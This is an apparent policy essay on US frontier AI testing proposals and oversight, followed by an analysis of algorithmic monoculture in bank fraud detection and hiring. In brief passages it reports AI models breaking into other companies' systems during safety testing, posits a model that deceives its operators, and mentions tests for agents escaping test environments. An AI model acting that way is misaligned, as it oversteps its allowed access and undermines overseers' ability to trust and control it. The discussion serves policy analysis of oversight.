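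The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". CAISI used to publish some of its own results, including an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports while the executive order was being implemented, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The framework was complete by August, but the reports had not resumed by November.

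### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that it leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

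The accord's deadlines were set on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before anyone knows what minimum standards the auditors should apply. This may not matter much if the auditors' real work starts in February. It matters more that each company hires its own auditor, and that by November the government had not said how it would monitor whether companies keep their promises.

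The accord also covers a slightly different set of companies from the testing agreements. Its six companies include Meta and Nvidia, which were not part of the May announcement, but not Microsoft, which agreed to testing in May.

### What S. 2938 would require

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the main proposal for compulsory testing, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme for evaluating advanced AI.

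The bill applies to any AI system whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, meaning individual calculations. Ten thousand chips each performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 116 days to do that many. This threshold lets a developer know before it starts training whether the law will apply, whereas under the executive order it has to wait for the NSA's decision. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. As developers learn to get more out of each operation, models below the threshold will match today's models above it. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it, so the threshold could go out of date as OFHEO's mortgage model did.

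Developers would have to take part in the programme and give the department whatever it needed on request, which could include the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model). Nobody could release an advanced system without meeting these duties, and publishing a model for anyone to download would count as releasing it. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

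The duty to take part begins when a company takes steps to start training a model, so it also covers models used only internally. This is a strength of the bill, because some of the most alarming incidents have happened before release. Nolan reports that by August 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during safety testing.

The demand for weights could also leave the department holding copies of every frontier model in the country, which would be a major target for spies. The executive order makes the government's access subject to protections for cybersecurity, confidentiality and intellectual property, and against insider threats, but S. 2938 has no such provisions.

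Suppose the department finds that a new model deceives its operators and gives expert attackers real help against a power grid. The department would write the developer a formal report, recommend ways to contain the model, and use the findings in its advice to Congress. The developer could still release the model, because the ban on release applies to developers that refuse to take part, and the bill sets no pass mark for those that take part. The bill also doesn't clearly require a developer to wait for the results, though the department might argue that releasing a model halfway through the tests is not taking part.

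Developers would be fined for withholding a model from the testers, regardless of how safe it is. Hawley and Blumenthal present the programme as a way to gather evidence for later rules. That order is defensible, since nobody yet knows where to set a pass mark. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements, and then update it every year. The programme would also have to develop options for managing superintelligent AI if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

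The bill provides no appeal. A developer could presumably contest a fine in court, but a bad report has no direct legal effect, so there may be nothing for a court to overturn. The report could still harm the developer if it leaked. Because the tests are classified, the developer might not be allowed to see the questions its model failed.

Some of the definitions would also need work before anyone could use them to count incidents. The programme must estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". These incidents include loss of control, which covers any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, that definition includes a chatbot replying in English after its operator told it to use French. Every model does something like this, so the results would depend on what the department chose to count.

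### Who would test, and who could say no

The other proposals divide the work differently.

| Proposal | Who tests or audits | Who sets the standard | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | The Energy Department | The Energy Department designs the tests, with no pass mark | Nobody, if the developer takes part |
| Great American AI Act, a House draft | Private auditors, licensed by CAISI and hired by the developer | The developer writes its own safety framework, and the auditor judges whether it is adequate | No such power reported |
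| Bills to put CAISI into law | CAISI | CAISI, through voluntary standards (Senate bill) | No such power reported |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | Government and outside testers, with independent audits | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent | Undecided |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators, who would need no licence | Unclear | A court, if the government proves an imminent catastrophic risk |

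The Great American AI Act is apparently the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, a broad AI bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the earlier draft was 269 pages long and covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish risk assessments of their models and hire a licensed auditor, who would report to CAISI. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which drew immediate opposition. Some of these terms may have changed since. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models during testing. But the House speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that the House would not act on AI before its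 recess, which lasted until after the November elections.

Obernolte's narrower bill to put CAISI into law has made the most progress. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and it then needed a full House vote. S. 3952, a Senate bill by the Republican Todd Young, would also put the centre into law.

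Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, supports Young's bill, but her own framework, published on 7 October, goes much further. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that it would subject models to "continuous" testing and require developers to report serious safety incidents. The framework has no legislative text yet. A committee aide said negotiators would have to work out the penalties, which might be civil or criminal.

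Anthropic circulated its draft AI safety bill confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. Safety campaigners called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws.

On appeals, Anthropic's draft favors developers the most, because the government would have to persuade a judge before it could block anything. That protects a company from an official with a grudge or a faulty test. But "imminent" is a strict standard. If a model could teach a novice to make a dangerous virus, a court might well decide that nothing was imminent until somebody tried, and by then the model might be on millions of computers. A law could instead let an agency delay a release for a few weeks while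 a court heard the case quickly.

In September, Stan (2026) reported that Senate negotiators had considered giving the government the power to block unsafe models (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On 29 September, the day of the accord, the Democrat Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a different AI safety bill without a vote, but the Republican Ted Cruz's objection was enough to stop it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

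S. 2938 has also made little progress. When Trump signed the June order, Hawley argued for using his bill to make the order's reviews compulsory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). In September he and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill by 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

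### The case for government testers

The best argument for having the state run the tests is that some of the answers are secret. A private tester who asks a model to solve a problem in nuclear weapon design can't score the reply without knowing whether the design would work, and in the United States that knowledge is classified. Even the question could reveal something, because it shows which problem is worth solving. The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it employs people who can write the question and mark the answer, which is a good reason for S. 2938 to choose this department. AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) records a House bill of July 2026 that would set up a separate nuclear evaluation programme under the department's nuclear security agency.

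The argument supports state testing only where the state knows something others don't. Cantwell's aide distinguished between tests on biological and nuclear weapons, which might need national security expertise, and tests of whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment, which an outside group might do better. Hacking is in between, since private security firms know a great deal about it but the NSA probably knows of unpublished attacks.

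The other argument for government testing is that CAISSI gets no fees from the companies it tests, so it can fail a model without losing income. Under the accord and the Great American draft, the company pays the auditor and may not rehire one that delivers bad news. Licensing auditors reduces this problem, because they also risk losing their licence, but doesn't remove it.

The centre has little income to lose. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, that would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computers. Obernolte's bill would double the sum. He called even that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. OpenAI has also asked for more money for the centre. A company has some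 reason to want a competent official tester, since a clean result from a weak one won't convince anybody.

A government tester can also give people results they have reason to trust. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, draws a comparison with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the data and uses it to set safety standards. Families can use those results when choosing a car, but a hospital can't use CAISSI's tests to choose an AI model if CAISSI doesn't publish the results.

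### Who gives CAISSI its instructions

CAISI's independence from the companies matters less if the centre depends on politicians. In April 2026, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

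On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said there had been problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier.

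The Associated Press published a similar account on 8 November. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned a report on AI's risks from his science advisers, and it promised "continued U.S. leadership".

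Both accounts rely on unnamed people, but they came from different sources a month apart and agree on the direction, so they are probably right in substance. Neither shows that anyone has changed a test result. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, which is also plausible because it has little of either.

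The most worrying part is that the arrangement is described as informal. If a written order puts CAISI under the White House, Congress can read it and ask the responsible official why a report was held back. Under an informal arrangement, the Commerce Department is still responsible on paper for decisions that somebody else may be making. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, but it may not know whom to ask.

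The House and Senate bills would put the centre into law, which could settle whom it answers to but would not guarantee its independence. OFHEO had its own statute but still relied on a Congress that the companies it supervised were lobbying heavily.

### Promoter, customer and tester

The US government also wants the American AI industry to win. When Lutnick renamed the centre in 2025, he said that it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". These aims conflict when an evaluation would hurt American companies. Publishing a critical report on DeepSeek served both aims, since it informed the public and embarrassed a Chinese competitor, but a critical report on an American model a week before its launch would serve only the first. It is unclear how CAISI would handle such a case, because the administration has stopped it from publishing either kind of report.

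The politicians above the centre have similar mixed interests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, which includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). His task is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI.

The government is also a customer, and its dispute with Anthropic illustrates what can go wrong. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said.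 But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

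A military buyer and a safety tester can want opposite things from the same model. If Claude refuses to help plan an attack, a tester may count that in its favour, while an officer who needs the plan has a product that doesn't work. The appeals judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The same ability is useful to a safety regulator, because a developer that can still change a model can correct a dangerous fault in it.

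The NSA has a similar conflict. It defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so a model that is very good at hacking is both a threat for it to assess and a tool it might want. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the government gets those models before the other trusted partners do.

If Anthropic takes part in that process, it has to show unreleased models to an agency of the department it is fighting in court. There is no public sign that the dispute has affected any test. But because the tests are classified and the framework is secret, Anthropic's only evidence of fair treatment would be whatever the agencies chose to share.

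## What happens when every firm relies on the same tool

Suppose a fraudster moves stolen money through mule accounts at three banks, and each bank's detector misses 10% of mule accounts. If the detectors err independently, the money gets past all three one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the banks share one detector that makes the same mistake at each of them, the money gets through one time in ten, which is a hundred times as often, even though each bank's miss rate is still 10%.

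Real detectors lie between these extremes. The correlation between two detectors' errors, ρ, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same cases. When both have the miss rate m, the chance that both miss a case is:

m² + ρm(1 − m)

The first part is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is what the correlation adds. With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the sum is 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055, more than five times the 0.01 expected from independent detectors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a more general version that allows the two error rates to differ.

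Even when every bank uses the same tool, its misses along a chain of payments will rarely be perfectly correlated, because the accounts usually belong to different people. A tool that misses a student's account at one bank may still catch a pensioner's at the next. The worst case is one person who holds accounts at every bank in the chain and behaves the same way at each.

With three or more detectors, the correlation between each pair doesn't determine how often they all miss. If m is 0.1 and every pair among three detectors has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all three miss could be anywhere from 1% to 5.5%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) makes the same point about AI models. On one maths test, 17 models all failed on 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times the share predicted by a standard model based on pairwise correlations. On a science test, there was no question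 among 130 that all 52 models got wrong. A supervisor that wants to know how often every bank's detector fails at once therefore has to count those cases directly.

The same arithmetic applies to honest customers. Suppose a million of them each apply for accounts at three banks, and each bank's detector wrongly flags 1% of them. The banks will make 30,000 wrongful refusals whether or not they share a detector. If the detectors are independent, about 29,700 people are refused by at least one bank, but only one person is refused by all three. If the banks share a detector, all three refuse the same 10,000 people. With two banks whose detectors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, both would refuse about one honest customer in 200, compared with one in 10,000 if the errors were independent.

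A customer wrongly flagged by one bank loses a few hours applying to another, but a customer wrongly flagged by every bank may have nowhere to receive wages. The false alarm rate can be 1% in both cases, so it doesn't measure this difference in harm.

### When a fraudster needs only one bank

A shared detector helps against a fraudster who needs only one account and can apply to several banks. Independent detectors give any rejected applicant, honest or not, another chance at the next bank. If three banks use independent detectors that each miss 10% of fraudsters, the chance that at least one bank accepts a fraudster who applies to all three is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If the banks share one detector with the same miss rate, the chance is 10%, because a second application gets the same answer as the first.

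If a fraud can target only one particular bank, it doesn't matter whether other banks' tools would miss it too. That bank is safer with a shared tool that misses 5% of frauds than with its own tool that misses 10%.

A sufficiently accurate shared detector can also catch more chains than separate detectors do. Two separate detectors with miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5 let 5.5% of two-bank chains through, so a shared detector that misses 5% does slightly better even in its worst case. But to beat three fully independent detectors with the same 10% miss rate, it would have to miss fewer than one in a thousand. The case for sharing therefore depends on how much pooling data lowers the miss rate and how similar the banks' own detectors would have been.

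### What pooled data adds

The best-known attempt to measure the benefit of pooling is *Project Aurora* (2023), by the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks. The team simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses with accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries. They then added laundering schemes in which money spreads out through layers of accounts and comes together again within 14 days.

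Fixed rules found at most 25% of the launderers when each institution applied them to its own payments. The best machine-learning model, a graph neural network, found about 80% when it could analyse payments across all six countries. Graph neural networks learn from the links between accounts as well as from the accounts themselves.

In practice, privacy law would limit what banks can pool, so the team also tried arrangements that disguise the data or leave it where it is:

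| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms compared with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions train a joint model but keep their data | Slightly under 70% | 40% |
| Each country pools its institutions' data | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| Each country pools its data, and the countries train a joint model | About 70% | Over 75% |
| All six countries pool their data | About 75% | 80% |

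The project's headline result, which BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* page repeats, is that machine learning on pooled data found up to three times as many launderers as fixed rules did at separate institutions. Machine learning found more than twice as many as the rules even when each institution worked alone, so pooling explains the smaller part of the improvement. Raising the share of launderers found from somewhat over half to 80% would still be a large gain.

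The top row of the table is the most relevant to monoculture. Those institutions shared a model but not data, and their false alarms fell by 40%, about as much as at institutions using machine learning on their own. Banks that share only a model therefore risk making the same errors, and they see a smaller reduction in false alarms than banks that pool data.

Aurora probably overstates what a real system would achieve. The team chose complex schemes because they suited the project's aims, but a single bank is least able to detect such schemes. Its data had no missing fields, whereas Merkantil Bank in Hungary sent the central fraud filter no device locations in its first weeks. The team also assumed in its models that launderers' habits stay the same over time. As of July 2025, the hub was planning real-world trials.

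### A more accurate tool that leaves everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that firms can end up worse off with a shared tool, even if nothing goes wrong with it and it is more accurate than anything they had before.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Two firms will each hire one of three candidates. One candidate is excellent and the other two are useless, but the firms don't know which one is excellent. They hire in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Each firm's own interviewers rank the excellent candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. A vendor's algorithm ranks the excellent candidate first 80% of the time, second 10% and third 10%, but it gives both firms the same list. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

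| | Rival uses its own interviewers | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own interviewers | 47% | 43% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 53% | 45% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 45% chance of hiring the excellent candidate, compared with 47% if both had kept their interviewers. When both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, so neither hires the excellent candidate if the algorithm ranks them third, which happens 10% of the time. With separate interviewers, the second firm assesses the remaining candidates independently, and the excellent candidate goes unhired less than 7% of the time.

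Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, however good two firms' interviewers are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt and that will leave them jointly worse off. The theorem assumes that each firm hires one person, that both value candidates in the same way, and that candidates accept any offer. It also needs two conditions on the rankings. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice on each must on average be better than its second choice. And the firm that hires second must do better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking.

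The theorem doesn't show that every shared algorithm does this. In the example, sharing is better for both firms when the algorithm ranks the excellent candidate first more than about 87% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concluded that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

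The result applies fairly directly to bank lending, where banks compete for the same good borrowers. It applies less well to fraud detection, since banks don't compete for money mules. But independent checks are still valuable there, because when money moves from one bank to another, the second bank's check adds much less if it repeats the first bank's mistakes.

### People whom every system rejects

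*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) tested whether commercial AI systems fail the same people. It compared three companies' systems on each of eleven datasets. On recordings of spoken digits, the systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates between 22% and 47%. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors were independent.

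Part of the explanation is probably that some cases are just hard. But the researchers easily labelled a random sample of facial expressions that all three systems in another test had got wrong.

They also found that improvements mostly help people whom another system already serves. When one company improved its system, both competitors had failed on only 10% of the cases it fixed, compared with 27% of the cases it could have fixed. Better products from competing vendors may therefore do little for a customer whom every bank's detector wrongly flags.

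The largest study of real decisions, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers, all screened by the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, and a model for each job either recommends them or rejects them. Among people who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the decisions had been independent at that rate, about one in 6,000 of these applicants would have been rejected from all ten. This comparison is rough because some jobs reject more people than others, but the study's more careful baseline was also well below the observed rate.

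Most of these applicants faced different models, because employers rarely shared one. But pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so the models all used the same information. In a simulation, applicants had to submit 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. The data don't show who would have done the job well, so they are evidence that the models agreed, but not that they were wrong.

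Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, note that if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job however the firms choose. The firm that hires second may want its rival's runner-up, so a candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by another, and monoculture then changes who is excluded but not how many.

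Hedden and Raghavan accept that this reasoning fails if each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, but they consider that unrealistic because it would mean that using a variety of tools creates jobs. A fixed cutoff is quite realistic for fraud detection, because a bank has no set number of accounts to fill. When it wrongly refuses a customer, the account doesn't go to someone else. The exclusion argument is therefore stronger for fraud scores than for hiring, where most of the research has been done.

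Letting banks set their own thresholds, as Hungary does, helps some of these people. A payment with a score of 75 may fail at one bank and go through at another, but a mistaken score of 98 will probably cause trouble at every bank. But Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many. If a detector wrongly flags farmers, for example, its operator can fix the problem for every bank at once.

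### Learning to beat one detector

Fraudsters can also exploit a shared tool. Suppose a gang opens accounts at one bank and tries different amounts, delays and account histories until its payments go through. It may lose 20 accounts before it finds a pattern that works. If 20 banks share the same detector, that pattern works at all of them, whereas with different detectors the gang would have to repeat much of the search at each bank. The gang therefore has reason to put far more effort into finding a pattern that defeats a shared detector.

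Kleinberg and Raghavan note that computer security researchers often compare the danger of relying on the same tool to a field of identical crops that one disease can wipe out. Green Dam's security flaws posed the same kind of danger. Employees may also leak information about a shared fraud detector. If an employee at one small bank sells information about which payments score highly, every other bank that uses the scores is at risk too.

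The defenders also benefit. A central operator can notice the same odd test payments at five banks and protect every firm with one update. Whether the gang or the operator benefits more depends mainly on how quickly the operator learns of the new method and retrains the model. The American mortgage regulator's outdated stress test shows the harm that slow updates can do.

*Project Hertha*, by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, gives some idea of how much less a detector catches when launderers use a new method. It used synthetic data on 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, with 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. The team left three types out of the training data. Banks that combined their own data with a network-wide score found 57% of the accounts in familiar schemes but only 41% of those in new ones. Nobody in the simulation was trying to evade the detector, so a gang that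 was trying would probably keep more of its accounts hidden.

### Would banks choose different tools anyway?

Letting each bank choose its own detector might not prevent monoculture. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms choose freely and both pick the shared algorithm. Hiring shows the same tendency. Bommasani and colleagues report that by May 2023 more than 60% of the 100 largest American companies used the screening vendor HireVue. The governor of India's central bank warned about this kind of reliance on a few private suppliers.

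When firms choose their own tools, their decisions can still vary. Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large American firms. The number of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was close to what independent decisions would produce. Some of the firms probably used algorithms and others didn't, and those that did probably bought from different vendors.

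Firms that use models from different vendors may still get the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

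Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If they all used one model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the share fell to about 20%, still far above the 0.3% under random ranking. Some of those 20% may have been poor candidates whom any competent model would reject.

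Gorbett and colleagues, two of whom work at the American bank Capital One, measured what a bank gains by pairing models from different families. Fifteen models judged whether the same statements were true. In one version of the test, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, errors were again less correlated across families, but pairs from different families both accepted a slightly larger share of the false statements.

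The formula for shared misses explains why. If two detectors each miss 10% of cases, lowering the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of cases both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Lowering each detector's miss rate to 8% instead has about the same effect. A bank choosing a second detector should therefore care at least as much about its accuracy as about who made it.

Fraud detectors could be less alike than the language models these studies tested, because each bank trains its own on different customers. A supervisor could find out by running every bank's detector on the same confirmed mule accounts and counting the accounts that all of them miss. It should do this before building a shared tool, because the result would show how much variety among detectors could be lost by replacing them.

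### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Effect on accuracy | Errors that banks still share |
|---|---|---|
| Share data but not models | Keeps the benefit of pooling, but some banks will build poor models | Gaps and mistakes in the pooled data |
| Use the shared score as one input | Improves on the score or the bank's model alone, in simulation | Errors in the score, especially at banks with weak models |
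| Approve several tools | Some banks use a tool that is worse than the best one | Cases that every tool finds hard |
| Stagger updates | Some banks wait for improvements | Errors that existed before the update |

**Sharing data but not models.** A clearing company could tell each bank how many other banks an account has received money from in the past hour, and leave the bank to decide what that means. This uses the part of Aurora that seemed to help most. But *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that separate models trained on shared data reliably tend to fail the same individuals. If one bank mistakenly reports seasonal workers as mules, every bank's model may learn the mistake. Small banks would also lose the main benefit of a tool like MuleHunter, which is that someone else builds it.

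Hertha tested using the payment system's shared score as one input to banks' own models. Banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts, compared with 39% for the score alone, because banks know more about their own customers. When banks added the score to their models and learned from past cases when to rely on it, they found 49%. Every method flagged the same number of accounts, so the extra detections also meant fewer false alarms.

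This remedy improves accuracy, at least on synthetic data, but it works only if banks are free to disregard the score where it performs badly. A bank that follows the score because it fears its inspector would be closer to the version that found 39%, and would make the same errors as every other bank that does so. A bank without its own model also has little to combine the score with.

**Approving several tools** may reduce accuracy very little. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), summarizing earlier research, notes that for many tasks there are several equally accurate models that disagree about particular people. But if the approved tools differ in quality, the supervisor has to accept more misses at some banks. For example, if the best tool misses 8% of money mules, the runner-up misses 12%, and half the banks use each, the average miss rate is 10% instead of the 8% it would be if every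 bank used the best tool.

In return, fewer chains get through. If the two tools' errors have a correlation of 0.3, both tools miss the same case about 3.6% of the time. But half of all two-bank chains run through banks that use the same tool. Even if those banks always err together, the share of chains that get through still falls from 8% to 6.8%. This benefit is modest, and it would disappear under less favorable assumptions.

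A bank could instead run several tools and follow the majority, but that can be less accurate than using the best tool alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a vote among 15 models got 84.3%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer and outvoted it. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a well-designed combination can match or beat a set of separate algorithms, although they are unsure whether firms could build one in practice. Even a good combination would flag some people by mistake, and every bank using it would flag those same people.

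The operator could stagger updates, giving a new version to a quarter of the banks each week. Suppose the banks together handle a million honest payments a day, and a faulty update raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 3%. Updating every bank at once would cause 20,000 extra false alarms a day, while updating a quarter of them would cause 5,000 and give the operator time to stop the rollout.

Releasing an update to banks in stages means missing a few more frauds when the update is good. If the update lowers the miss rate from 10% to 8% and there are 1,000 frauds a week, spreading it over four weekly steps means missing about 30 more in total than updating every bank at once. In ordinary weeks, that is a small loss to accept for protection against a bad update. But when a gang has just found a way past the old version, the operator should be able to update every bank immediately, because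 the gang will move to whichever banks are still waiting.

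## Who judges a tool that the supervisor built

Staggering updates or approving a second tool limits the damage from a faulty tool only if somebody finds the fault. The table shows who could find it in each case.

| Tool | Built by | Run by | Checked by | Use enforced by | Degree of compulsion | Error rates public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KVR fraud scores, Hungary | GIRO and its owner, the MNB | GIRO | No outside check known | The MNB | Data required; banks must take scores into account | No |
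| MuleHunter, India | RBIH, a Reserve Bank subsidiary | Banks | RBIH; banks can sample their own alerts | Nobody | Urged | No |
| Green Dam, China | Two companies, for the ministry | Computer owners | The ministry, then uninvited outsiders | The ministry | Required of manufacturers, then suspended | No |
| Daesh video classifier, Britain | ASI, for the Home Office | Platforms | ASI | Nobody | Offered | Yes |
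| Detectors under technology notices, Britain | Any developer | Platforms | Ofcom or its appointee | Ofcom | Required after a notice | No accredited tool announced by mid-November 2026 |
| EU Centre software, as proposed in 2022 | The Centre | Online services | The Centre | Nobody | Offered | Does not exist yet |
| Mortgage stress test, US | OFHEO | OFHEO | OFHEO | OFHEO | Required | No, though the equations were |
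| Bank stress test, US | The Fed | The Fed | A separate Fed unit and outside academics | The Fed | Required | No, though the Fed is opening up its models |
| Moonshot, Singapore; Inspect, Britain | AI Verify Foundation; AI Security Institute | Any tester | Anyone, since the code is public | Nobody | Offered | Outsiders can look for errors themselves |
| Frontier model tests, US | CAISSI and other agencies | The same agencies | No outside check known | Nobody | Offered | No |

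Only the Home Office published error rates for its tool, which nobody had to use. It may have published them because it had to persuade firms to use the tool, although MuleHunter is also voluntary and the Reserve Bank has refused to release even a national total for it.

### Three conflicts of interest

Reviewing one's own work creates a conflict of interest because a reviewer who finds a serious flaw has to admit a mistake. China's industry ministry chose Green Dam and vouched for its testing, and outsiders soon found serious security flaws in it.

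A supervisor that promotes its own tool has a conflict of interest because it starts to count adoption as success. The Reserve Bank of India set itself a target for the number of banks using MuleHunter, and it could meet that target without knowing how often the tool was wrong.

The third conflict arises when a supervisor can use the data firms give the tool as evidence against them. In Hungary, banks must report suspected frauds to GIRO, a subsidiary of the central bank, and the central bank also audits the banks' fraud prevention.

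Suppose a Hungarian bank lets through a payment with a score of 88, and it turns out that a fraudster tricked the customer. The bank's report helps train GIRO's model, but it is also written evidence that the bank let the payment through despite a warning. If the bank expects its inspectors to see the report, it has a reason to record the case as a dispute between customer and payee, and the model is then trained to treat the payment as honest. There is no public sign that any bank has done this, but it would be hard to detect.

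American aviation had the same problem. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration set up a program for pilots to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, but soon concluded that pilots would report more freely to another organization. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports and removed identifying details before sharing them.

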